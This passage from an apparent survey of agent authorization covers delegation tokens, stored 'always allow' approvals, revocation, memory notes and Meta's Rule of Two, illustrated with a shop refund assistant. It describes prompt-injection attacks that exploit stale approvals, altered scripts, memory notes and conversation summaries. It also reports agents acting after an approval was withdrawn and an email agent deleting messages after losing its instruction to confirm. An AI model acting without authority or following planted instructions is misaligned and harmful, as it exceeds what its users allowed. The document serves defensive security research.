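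AgentCap can also revoke rights automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score after each refused or abnormal call. After three such calls, the score is 0.274 and the agent loses all its rights. Each normal call raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and the maximum of 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so with these settings a single refused call would stop an agent from making payments until it had completed 79 normal calls. That seems severe if the refusal was a mistake.

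*Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends limiting the number of operations when revocation might arrive late. If W2 allowed only three refunds, the shop could lose at most 135 euros through it, however long revocation took.

### One limit for many sub-agents

The subset rule is useful for classification because it holds for chains of any length. The shop can work out a class from W0 before the refund assistant starts, and that class covers every right the assistant later passes on, even to agents that don't exist yet. If two sub-agents combine tokens W1 and V1, both derived from W0, they gain no rights beyond W0, because W1 ∪ V1 ⊆ W0.

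This holds for individual calls but not for totals. In an example from Subramanian and Sengupta, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000, and Atlas passes $1,500 of it to an agent that books flights. If Atlas gave the same amount to each of the example's four helpers, for flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport, each grant would be smaller than Atlas's own, but together they would come to $6,000. AgentCap's published rule has the same gap, because it compares each child's budget with its parent's and doesn't add up the children's budgets. To enforce a total, the payment service needs a running count for the whole chain as well as the tokens.

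The guarantee also applies only to individual tokens, so an agent with tokens from two parents may have more authority than either parent. Agents can pool authority even without exchanging tokens. Suppose one agent may read the shop's customer records, and another, with a token from a marketing firm, may email anyone. If they can exchange messages, the first can send the records to the second, which can email them out, and every call will pass its checks. AgentCap prevents the second agent from using the first one's token, but not from receiving what the first one read. An agent can also make calls on another's behalf, which Bucci and colleagues give as a reason that bans on further delegation fail in practice. A risk class should therefore cover all the agents that can communicate with each other and reflect what their combined permissions allow.

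Even a single narrow grant can be misused. Niyikiza's draft doesn't control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often, so the payout agent could keep refunding Ana until 10:05.

An attacker can also influence how an agent narrows a token. Suppose Ben's false complaint causes the returns agent's model to output that the shop owes him 100 euros. The agent then creates a token that covers only Ben and has a limit of 100 euros. The token satisfies every rule in the draft, so the payout agent pays him. ScopeGate avoids this problem by keeping all model output out of its policy, whereas a delegation chain lets a model write the next agent's policy within the limits of its own agent's token. The shop can check W1 for the most Ben could receive in one refund, but how often false complaints succeed depends on the returns agent's model.

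## Approvals that outlast the task they were given for

A delegation token usually expires, but an approval that a person clicks often has no end date. When a coding agent needs to run a command its settings don't allow, it prompts the user, who can typically allow the command once or always. If the user picks "always", the software saves a rule and stops prompting. That rule may become residual authority, still working months later in another project when nobody remembers the reason for it.

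People often answer a permission request with "always" so that the agent stops asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding tool proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules such as "anything run with Python", which Anthropic considers about as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. The post announces a mode meant to reduce permission requests, so Anthropic had a reason to stress how little those requests achieve.

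Granted authority is supposed to be what someone deliberately allowed, but many stored approvals barely meet that description. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompt, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hid what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

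### What a stored approval covers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, read the source code of eight coding agents to determine what each saves when a user approves an action. They checked their findings by changing one detail of a command at a time and seeing whether the agent asked for approval again. Four agents save approvals that later tasks can reuse. The others rely on settings the user configures, keep approvals within one conversation, or save only refusals.

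Zhang and colleagues measured how fast authority accumulates. They took harmless jobs from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, and built up the approvals those jobs would produce. They then took actions from other tasks that a newly installed agent would have asked permission for, and counted how many the agent now ran without asking.

| Agent | What the saved rule must match | Share that no longer needs a question |
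|---|---|---|
| Goose | Name of the tool | 1.00 after one task |
| Gemini CLI | Name of the command | 0.84 after 64 tasks |
| Codex | Opening words of the command | 0.12 after 64 tasks |
| OpenCode | Exact command | 0.11 after 64 tasks |

If a user lets Gemini CLI run "chmod 644 note.txt", which changes who may read one note, the saved rule covers the chmod command with any file and any setting. Goose saves only the name of the tool, so a user who permanently approves one shell command approves all of them. Gemini CLI was at 0.12 after one task and 0.44 after two.

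Codex and OpenCode had almost the same results, even though Codex's rules look broader as written. An approval's effect depends partly on how closely later work resembles earlier work, so a rule's wording isn't enough to predict it. Codex's rules also apply across projects, and matching a rule can change how a command runs. In a contained test, Codex's sandbox blocked writing a file outside the project, but the mode Codex selects after a match allowed it.

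A rating based on the permissions at installation is therefore out of date soon after the agent starts work. Permissions accumulate from task to task, so the class can only rise until someone deletes a rule. A company could recalculate the class after each approval, or rate the agent from the start as if the user had already approved everything it can ask for. The second method would be accurate for Goose after a single task, but it would overstate the risk of Codex, which still asks permission for 88% of these actions after 64 tasks.

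Most commercial agents let users delete permission rules, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Few of the 21 research papers and open-source systems it surveys include a way for users to change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

### Three factors in a successful attack

A stored approval does harm only if the agent tries to misuse it. Zhang and colleagues split the probability that an attack succeeds into three factors:

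Pr(success) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(silent execution | attempt) × Pr(success | silent execution)

The first is the probability that the model attempts the harmful action. The second is the probability that a stored approval lets an attempted action run without a new request for approval. The third is the probability that an action that has run achieves what the attacker wanted. It may not if, for example, the model fills in the wrong amount.

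They estimated the factors for six models on 508 attacked cases from AgentDojo, with approvals saved by tool name, as in Goose. They fixed each history of harmless tasks without checking whether it would help the attack, so any overlap was accidental. After 64 prior tasks, the figures for two of the models were:

- GPT-4.1: 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279
- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 0.476 × 0.995 × 0.741 = 0.351

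After one prior task, GPT-4.1's figures were 0.393 × 0.173 × 0.780 = 0.053. The first and third factors hardly changed between one prior task and 64, so the fivefold increase in successful attacks came almost entirely from the stored approvals.

| Model | Attempts, no prior tasks | Attempts, 64 prior tasks | Silent execution, 64 tasks | Attack success, 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.903 | 0.476 | 0.995 | 0.351 |
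| GPT-4.1 | 0.368 | 0.408 | 0.995 | 0.279 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.368 | 0.362 | 0.982 | 0.237 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.114 | 0.154 | 1.000 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

This experiment includes both comparisons needed to classify risk by authority. For a given model, success rose from zero with no stored approvals to as much as 0.351 with 64 tasks' worth. Across models that all had 64 tasks' worth of approvals, it ranged from zero to 0.351. The factors multiply, so either can bring the product close to zero. Once the second factor is nearly 1, the model accounts for most of the remaining differences.

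The model's share is also harder to determine. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in one case out of 508, so its silent-execution rate of 1.000 is based on a single attempt. All the attacks used one fixed template, and more carefully worded ones might succeed more often. Gemini's attempt rate fell by almost half as approvals accumulated, although the model never saw the list of approvals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refused action changes what the model does next, and they don't treat the fall as evidence that history makes the model safer.

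The zeros for a fresh start depend on the assumption that users would refuse every harmful action they were asked about, because the experiment withheld any harmful action that led to a question. Anthropic's users reject 3% of permission requests. They might well reject a strange bank transfer more often than a routine command, but asking gives little protection to someone who approves without reading.

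### Narrower approvals, and none at all

Zhang and colleagues then kept the same 64-task histories and changed how much of each approval the software saved. At the middle level, an approval to email one person covers everyone at the same internet domain, while at the exact level it covers only that person. The table leaves out Llama and Claude, which stayed near zero throughout.

| Model | By tool | By domain or similar group | By exact recipient or file | No reuse |
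|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.351 | 0.116 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.279 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.237 | 0.096 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.114 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

Exact matching removes most, but not all, of the risk because the saved rule doesn't include the reason for the approval. Suppose the refund assistant's manager lets it email a courier about a lost parcel, and the software saves the courier's address. A month later, the assistant reads a planted instruction to send that courier the full customer list, and the email goes out because the recipient matches.

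If approvals are never reused, earlier ones can't help an attacker, but the user has to approve every repeated action again, even one identical to an action they approved yesterday. Zhang and colleagues don't count these extra questions, which could well undo part of the benefit because frequent questions lead people to approve everything. Tying approvals to the current task has the same drawback. Progent, which derives permissions from the user's request, kept attack success at or below 0.009, and a version of PAuth that accepts only actions the current task requires kept it at zero. PAuth's zero follows from the test's design, because every harmful action in the test lay outside the user's task.

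*Options, Not Clicks* suggests a possible compromise. Its system, Conleash, offers an "Always Allow" limited to a boundary, such as one folder. Participants chose this option 3.5 times as often as they chose an unlimited "Always Allow" in the ordinary interface. They may therefore have had fewer questions to answer while granting less authority with each click, but the study had only 16 people and nine tasks.

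A narrow rule can also become dangerous when the command stays the same but its surroundings change. For example, if a user approves running a project's test script and someone later alters the script, the approval still applies. Zhang and colleagues tested 55 cases of this general kind on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, using harmless marker files instead of causing real damage. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. Codex and Goose ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but Goose's broad approvals made four of the five kinds of attack more successful, and Codex's narrower ones added little. In the two cases where only a script's contents had changed, the increase was 30 points for Codex and 90 for Goose.

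### Permissions in an agent's notes

An agent that works for weeks keeps notes about its job, and those notes may be the only record of who allowed what. A model usually writes them, so a mistake in the notes can create a permission that nobody gave.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes such a case from its benchmark, with no attacker involved. An approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows this to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The entry has no bearing on the buyer's permission, but the model adds refreshments to the notes. When a request for $6,000 of refreshments arrives, the agent places the order.

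Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as note-writers and two as agents acting on the notes, in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. Agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests on average when the note-writer received the whole history at once and filled in a structured record, but 27.7% when it updated the record piece by piece, as a long-running agent must. Once the notes contained a false permission, the agent acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected only the notes, it did so in one of 390 trials.

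Swapping one acting model for the other changed the average rate by less than a percentage point in each area. The choice of note-writer mattered much more, with average rates ranging from 6.6% to 23.0% across the ways of keeping notes. So a classification that records only the acting model can miss the model whose errors change the permissions.

Notes can also fail to record a revocation. In the cybersecurity cases, this happened mainly because the writer's update failed a format check, so the software kept the old notes and a withdrawn permission stayed in force. Deleting every permission that cited anyone without the power to grant it cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rewriting the notes from the full history after every three updates kept unauthorized actions below 7% in each area with little or no loss of useful work,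 but used up to three times as many input tokens. Errors can still return with the next few updates.

Summarizing a long conversation poses the same danger. Cerruti and colleagues report that in February 2026, an email agent's software condensed a conversation and dropped the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review. An attacker can exploit the same step. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a user asks what they spent in March, and a planted transaction description contains an instruction to pay someone. Progent blocks the transfer because the user's question doesn't call for a payment. The summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and Progent permits it because it treats the summary as the user's request.

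Fixing the permissions at the start of a session would avoid this, but then the agent can't do much else. In Fei and colleagues' tests, an agent with permissions fixed by the first request completed the second task in seven of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent derived new permissions for each request. Their remedy relies on the user's authenticated messages instead of the summary. It also checks that no message is missing, because dropping one such as "cancel that payment" would restore a permission the user had withdrawn.

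### Request, grant, use and closure

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, ordinary software that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. It revokes a permission as soon as the part of the task that needed it is over. Someone writes a contract for each task in advance, listing what the agent may use from the start, what it may ask for, and what it may never touch.

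In the main example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file of a program, the API file, into another that handles serialization (converting data into a form that can be stored or sent). At first it can use only the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test. The rest follows a cycle:

1. **Request.** The model asks for access to the serialization file. The contract lists this file as available on request, so the request can succeed. A request for the packaging notes would fail, because the contract forbids them.
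2. **Grant.** PORTICO creates one handle for reading the file and another for writing to it, and adds them to the tools that the model sees on its next turn.
3. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. **Closure.** When the test passes, PORTICO removes the handles from the model's tools and rejects any attempt to reuse them.

Each handle is close to a capability in Hardy's sense, and closing it has the same effect as Alice instructing R to drop its reference to Carol. The agent may still have the file's name, but the name alone gives no access. The model can't keep a grant open or reopen it by claiming that it still needs the file, because PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test that PORTICO launched or a decision by an authenticated person.

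Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both finished the task in all ten runs. PORTICO then rejected all ten attempts to read the file again after closure, while the other version permitted them. In a separate test, PORTICO blocked all six attempts to write through an old handle, while the other version carried them out.

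As with ScopeGate, the design nearly guarantees these results, so the numbers on lost work are more informative. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, an agent with only its initial rights succeeded in 21% of runs. Granting rights on request raised this to 87%, compared with 97% for a fixed list of allowed tools. In tests on real Python projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with the version without revocation. Some contracts ended a right too early or gave the agent no way to renew it, and some models didn't ask again.

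The protection also depends on the contract being correct. If its writer lists the wrong file as available on request, PORTICO will grant access to that file. In the main tests, Santos-Grueiro scored rule violations against the same contracts that PORTICO enforced, so the result of zero violations shows that PORTICO follows a contract but doesn't show whether people write correct contracts.

### Counting rights that nobody needs any more

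Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure how much authority an agent keeps after its last legitimate use. At each step t of a job, let A_t be the rights the agent could use and N_t the rights the step needs. Their total, Capability-Step Exposure, is

Σ |A_t \ N_t|,

which adds up the unneeded rights at every step. Part of that total is stale, meaning that the agent needed the right earlier and won't need it again.

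Yu and colleagues' three-step example also applies to a refund. The assistant reads the complaint, looks up the order and pays the customer, and each step needs its own right. The shop could grant all three rights at the start, grant each one when the assistant first needs it and leave it in place, or grant each one only for the step that needs it.

| Policy | Unneeded at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Stale part |
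|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| When first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| One step at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting rights later halves the total but leaves the stale part unchanged, because the assistant can still read complaints after it has finished with them. To remove the stale part, the assistant's rights have to end when it finishes.

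The same pattern appeared in 12 simulated jobs in storage, communication and cloud operations. Average exposure was 117.33 when the agent had every right in the test area, 26 when it had the task's rights from the start, 13 when it collected them as needed, and zero when each right lasted one step. Stale rights accounted for 13 of this exposure under each of the three policies that kept rights. At the end of a job, the agent still had an average of 22.33 usable rights under full access and 5.50 under the other two policies that kept rights.

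For a given job, an extra right can never lower the total, which is one of the properties proposed at the start for classifying agents. The measure can also distinguish between two agents that have the same permissions on paper but keep them for different lengths of time. Calculating it before deployment is harder, because someone has to know what each step will need. Yu and colleagues wrote the 12 jobs themselves and gave the one-step policy exact information about which right came next, so they treat its score of zero as the best any real system could do. The basic count weights every right equally, so unneeded access to a help page adds as much as unneeded access to a bank account.

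Little research has tested whether stale rights predict harm. Yu and colleagues ran one small case in which an email agent using Qwen2 7B received a planted request to send a second message to an outsider after sending the intended one. The model tried to send it in every run. The message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had the right to send and in none of the three where that right had ended. All three runs under each policy had the same result, so the case is a single demonstration and can't show how often this happens.

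### A right withdrawn halfway through

A person may withdraw an approval after the agent has checked it but before the action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published and fixed flaws in three agent products where an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In five of them, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. In the other 12, the product did something other than what the user had approved, even though nothing had changed.

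Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models can detect on their own that an approval no longer holds. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the approval ended or one of its conditions changed. In some runs the agent received no signal, in some it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent went ahead without authority.

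| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always respected a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked the status without being prompted. In some of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to learn the status, so those figures don't measure carelessness alone.

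To reliably prevent the use of outdated approvals, the service that carries out an action should check the approval at the moment the action takes effect. With that check in place, no unauthorized change went through, whichever model was acting. The service must confirm that a single approval is both still in force and for the current version of the request. Suppose a manager approves a refund on version 7 of a claim, the customer edits the claim, and the manager approves version 8 but then withdraws that approval. A service that checks the two conditions separately might find that the version 7 approval is still in force and that the withdrawn approval matches the current version, and pay a refund that nobody currently approves.

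In an example from *ResidualAuth*, an agent schedules a permitted data export, and the organization then revokes the grant to the agent's manager. The export should stop if the agent's permission depended entirely on that grant, but go ahead if someone else had independently granted the same permission. A list of what each agent may currently do can't distinguish the two cases, so the system has to record who granted each permission. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that a system must also handle jobs accepted before the revocation, by letting them finish, blocking them or moving them to a valid grant.

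### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking an agent's access does not remove what it has already read. PORTICO removes handles from the model's tools, but the text of the file stays in the conversation. Santos-Grueiro's check at the moment of action also does not cover information that has already been disclosed. If the shop withdraws the refund assistant's access to the mailbox at noon, the customers' addresses it read that morning may still be in its conversation or notes, and it can pass them on if it can still send email. A classification should therefore count a right to read as active for as long as the agent keeps what it read, even if the record shows the right as revoked.

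Revoking an approval also doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. If a shop withdraws an agent's right to issue refunds at 10:03, a refund paid at 10:02 stays paid. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that research concentrates on how agents accumulate and retrieve information, with less on how they recover from errors or give things up. They argue that a system should be able to trace each outside effect to the stored permission that allowed it. The shop could then find every refund made under an approval it regrets. To get the money back, someone who still has the right to do so must take another action, such as sending a request to the payment provider.

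## A rule about three permissions held together

A shop could give its refund assistant only narrow permissions that expire on time and still end up with a dangerous agent, because permissions can do more harm together than separately. Meta published a simple rule about this on 31 October 2025. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

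- untrusted input: it processes material that an attacker might have written
- sensitive access: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- outside effects: it can communicate externally or change state, for example by altering a file, a booking or a bank balance

A new session begins when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in the model's context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run on its own. Someone must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

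Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that manages a person's inbox. A spam message contains instructions to collect private email and forward it to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the theft. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment without real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless the user approves the draft.

The rule builds on a warning by Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, that an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. People often assemble this combination from several suppliers' tools, and no single supplier can prevent it. One tool can also provide all three. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public comments from anyone, open private code, and publish proposed changes that revealed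 it. Meta's rule also covers agents that delete files or move money, because it counts changing state as an outside effect.

Both ideas assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can control the agent. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study that supports this assumption. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defenses tested, although most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The rule therefore classifies agents purely by their authority, regardless of the model they use. But Meta intends it to apply only until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so progress in models could eventually make the rule unnecessary.

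### The refund assistant and two variants

The refund assistant has all three properties, and the shop can remove one in at least two ways. In the drafting variant, the assistant prepares refunds and a member of staff approves each one. In the warehouse variant, the assistant never sees customers' messages and pays when the warehouse scans a returned parcel.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outside effects | May run unsupervised |
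|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | Customers' email | Orders, payments | Pays refunds | No |
| Drafting variant | Customers' email | Orders | None without approval | Yes |
| Warehouse variant | None | Orders, payments | Pays refunds | Yes |

The drafting variant resembles a travel assistant that Meta describes, which searches the web and knows the user's private details but asks before booking or paying. This variant takes up staff time at the shop. The warehouse variant resembles Meta's coding agent, which can change production systems but reads only material from approved authors. This variant can't handle a complaint about damaged shoes. It also requires order records with no text from customers, since a gift message or delivery note could contain planted instructions.

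An agent may also change which properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, it browses the web without access to sensitive systems, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch must be one-way because the web pages remain in the model's context and may still influence it.

The rule passes two of the tests for a principled classification. Adding a property never lowers the class, and the shop can work out the class before the assistant handles its first email. It is less clear whether the rule predicts harm. Meta reports no experiment comparing agents that follow the rule with agents that don't. The rule also doesn't account for amounts, so an assistant that can refund five euros gets the same class as one that can empty the shop's account.

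### Pairs that can still do harm

Willison praised the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", even though an agent that processes untrusted input and can change things can do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without such access may write and communicate freely, but only somewhere harmless, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

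Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule but makes two of the properties overlap. Permission to pay refunds gives the assistant both an outside effect and access to a sensitive system. An assistant that reads email and pays refunds therefore has all three properties, even if it can't look up orders. The rule then comes close to requiring supervision before an agent with untrusted input does anything important, and somebody still has to decide what is important.

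The other pairs can do harm too. An agent with untrusted input and sensitive access can mislead its user, as Bunq's assistant could when it read a planted payment description. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's answers as a less serious outcome, but a convincing phishing message from one's own bank could be quite costly. Ruling out every way an agent might communicate is also hard. According to Willison, an agent can leak data by loading an image from the attacker's website or giving the user a link to click. An agent with sensitive access and outside effects but no untrusted input can still delete the wrong records. Meta excludes such mistakes from the rule's scope and presents the rule as a supplement to least authority.

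Meta acknowledges that supervision also fails if people approve without reading. The drafting variant therefore depends on how carefully a person checks the refunds before approving them. Meta also admits that the rule doesn't fit some useful agents well, such as those that work in the background, because asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

Memory can carry an attack from one session to another. Suppose the drafting variant reads a malicious email and saves a false note about the shop's refund policy, and the warehouse variant reads that note the next day. If the shop treats its own notes as trusted, neither session has all three properties, so the rule allows both. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this kind of attack, in which a document from a routine web search corrupts an agent's memory and affects an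 unrelated session weeks later. The shop should therefore treat a note as untrusted input if the agent that wrote it had read untrusted material.

### Acceptable alone, unacceptable together

For classification, the rule's most important feature is that it rates a combination higher than any of its parts. Let the class be 0 if an agent may run unsupervised and 1 if it may not. The drafting variant's properties, P, are untrusted input and sensitive access. The warehouse variant's, Q, are sensitive access and outside effects. Then class(P) = 0 and class(Q) = 0, but an agent with both sets has class(P ∪ Q) = 1, so

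class(P ∪ Q) > max(class(P), class(Q)).

A company therefore can't rate each permission separately and give the agent the highest rating it finds.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. In Spera's model, a rule such as {u₁, u₂} → f means that anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. In the earlier case of two agents that pool their authority, u₁ is permission to read the shop's customer records, u₂ is permission to email outsiders, and f is a leak of those records. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything that someone can obtain by applying the rules until nothing new appears:

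- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An ordinary diagram with arrows from one permission to another can't represent this without an extra node for "both", because an arrow from u₁ to f would mean u₁ alone was enough. The computation is still fast, taking time proportional to n + mk for n permissions and m rules with at most k conditions each.

Spera also shows that a company could record its decisions by listing only the smallest unsafe combinations of permissions, because any smaller set within a safe set is also safe. A proposed agent fails if its permissions include any combination on the list. Meta's rule is a list with one entry, the combination of all three properties. A shop could add its own entries, such as one combining permission to change a customer's bank details with permission to pay refunds, although the list could become very long if the shop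 has many permissions.

Spera concedes that security researchers have studied harmful combinations of privileges for decades. The paper also has a commercial side, since a provisional patent protects its methods. In its data, 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks included a step that needed two or more earlier results together. Such steps are evidently common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

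A company that approves each action separately can also miss a violation of its overall policy. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted on its own. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that checked the actions together eliminated the failures.

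Some violations are invisible even to a guard that watches a whole run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In another the same slot is a confidential job interview, everything else is identical, and the assistant offers Thursday. Both offers are truthful and allowed, but the choice between them depends on the secret. Pandey and colleagues express the policy as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′, that start from the same request:

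if D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′).

D is the information that the assistant may use, here the list of free slots, and α is the part of its answer that the policy covers. The condition compares runs, so a single run always satisfies it. A guard that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation, however intelligent it is. None of the six guards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. Nine language models almost always approved the individual actions in a pair of runs that together violated the condition, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. Real agents also vary at random, so even a guard that compares runs gets only statistical evidence of a violation.

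A deployer can avoid the problem by reducing what the assistant can read. If a forwarder passes on the free slots and hides the reasons for the busy ones, the assistant can't base its choice on those reasons. The permission "read the calendar" is too broad for this task, and narrowing it works for any model. But some assistants need a secret for one purpose and must ignore it for another, so the deployer can't simply hide it, and the model's behavior matters. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation, and no monitor was responsible for the result.

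### Is reading all email worse than spending 200 euros?

One agent ranks above another if it can do everything the other can and more. For example, an assistant that may read all email and spend 200 euros ranks above one that may only read the email. But if one agent may only read all email and another may only spend 200 euros, neither set of permissions contains the other, so this test can't rank them. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

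The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of permissions. Two permissions give four combinations: neither, email only, money only, and both. If no two combinations may tie, two rankings satisfy the test, one with email above money and one with money above email. Three permissions give eight combinations and 48 such rankings, and four give sixteen combinations and 1,680,384 rankings.

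Choosing among them requires a value judgment. The maximum financial loss is known here, but a mailbox might contain only delivery queries or might contain medical details. The shop pays for a wrong refund, while its customers suffer most if their messages leak, so a ranking that puts the 200 euros first gives more weight to the shop's interests. Capability-based security can specify exactly what each agent may do, but it provides no way to weigh privacy against money.

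Some scoring systems state openly how they weigh one kind of risk against another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, labels resources by whether they raise concerns about confidentiality (who can see something) or integrity (who can change it). Neither label ranks above the other, so the score uses the same multiplier for both: 1.35 at one level of control and 1.75 at a higher level. Treating them equally is also a judgment, and a hospital or a bank might reasonably disagree with it. The weights in published scorecards that add up several factors reflect similar judgments.

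A company doesn't always need a single ranking. It can describe an agent as "all email, no spending" and compare agents only when their permissions overlap in a way that allows comparison. To decide which agents may run unsupervised, it needs a list of unacceptable combinations, which still requires value judgments but far fewer than a full ranking does. A full ranking is necessary when an insurer wants one price or a regulator wants one threshold.

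### Can anyone work out what an agent could acquire later?

An agent's current permissions may let it obtain others. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied whether a computer can predict this. They used an access matrix, a table like the one for Tymshare's compiler. A system's rules determine who may change the table. For example, a file's owner may give someone else the right to read it. The safety problem is to work out whether any sequence of permitted changes could put a given right into a cell that didn't already contain it.

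They proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for every system. In the proof, a protection system imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each program in the table represents one cell of the tape, and a right the program has over itself represents the symbol in that cell. Ownership rights link the programs in order, and another right marks the machine's position and internal state. Each step of the machine corresponds to one permitted command, and the machine reaches its final state exactly when a particular right appears in the table. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can predict for every system whether the right will appear.

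This differs from the argument by Shi and colleagues that nobody can predict what an agent will attempt. The safety problem concerns only what the rules allow, regardless of what anyone will attempt, so a deployer who assumes the worst about every model still faces it.

Restricting the rules can make the problem solvable. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Such systems are unrealistic because a program can't create a file and become its owner in one command. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the original analysis of how hard this case is. The problem is also solvable if nobody can create new programs or files, but the computation probably takes exponential time. Harrison and colleagues stress that their result doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular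 system safe.

The take-grant model is a system with rules simple enough to analyze quickly. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in the same year, 1976, that they could decide its safety in linear time. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws programs and resources as nodes, and rights as labeled arrows between them. There are four rules:

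- **Take:** if X has the take right over Y, X can copy any right that Y has.
- **Grant:** if X has the grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- **Create:** X can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up rights that it has.

Suppose the refund assistant has the grant right over a payout agent, and the payout agent has the right to pay from the shop's account. The assistant has no right to pay. It also can't take rights from the payout agent. The assistant can still get the right to pay, using a new folder as the fourth node:

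1. The assistant creates the folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The assistant gives the payout agent the grant right over the folder.
3. The payout agent grants the folder the right to pay from the account.
4. The assistant takes that right from the folder.

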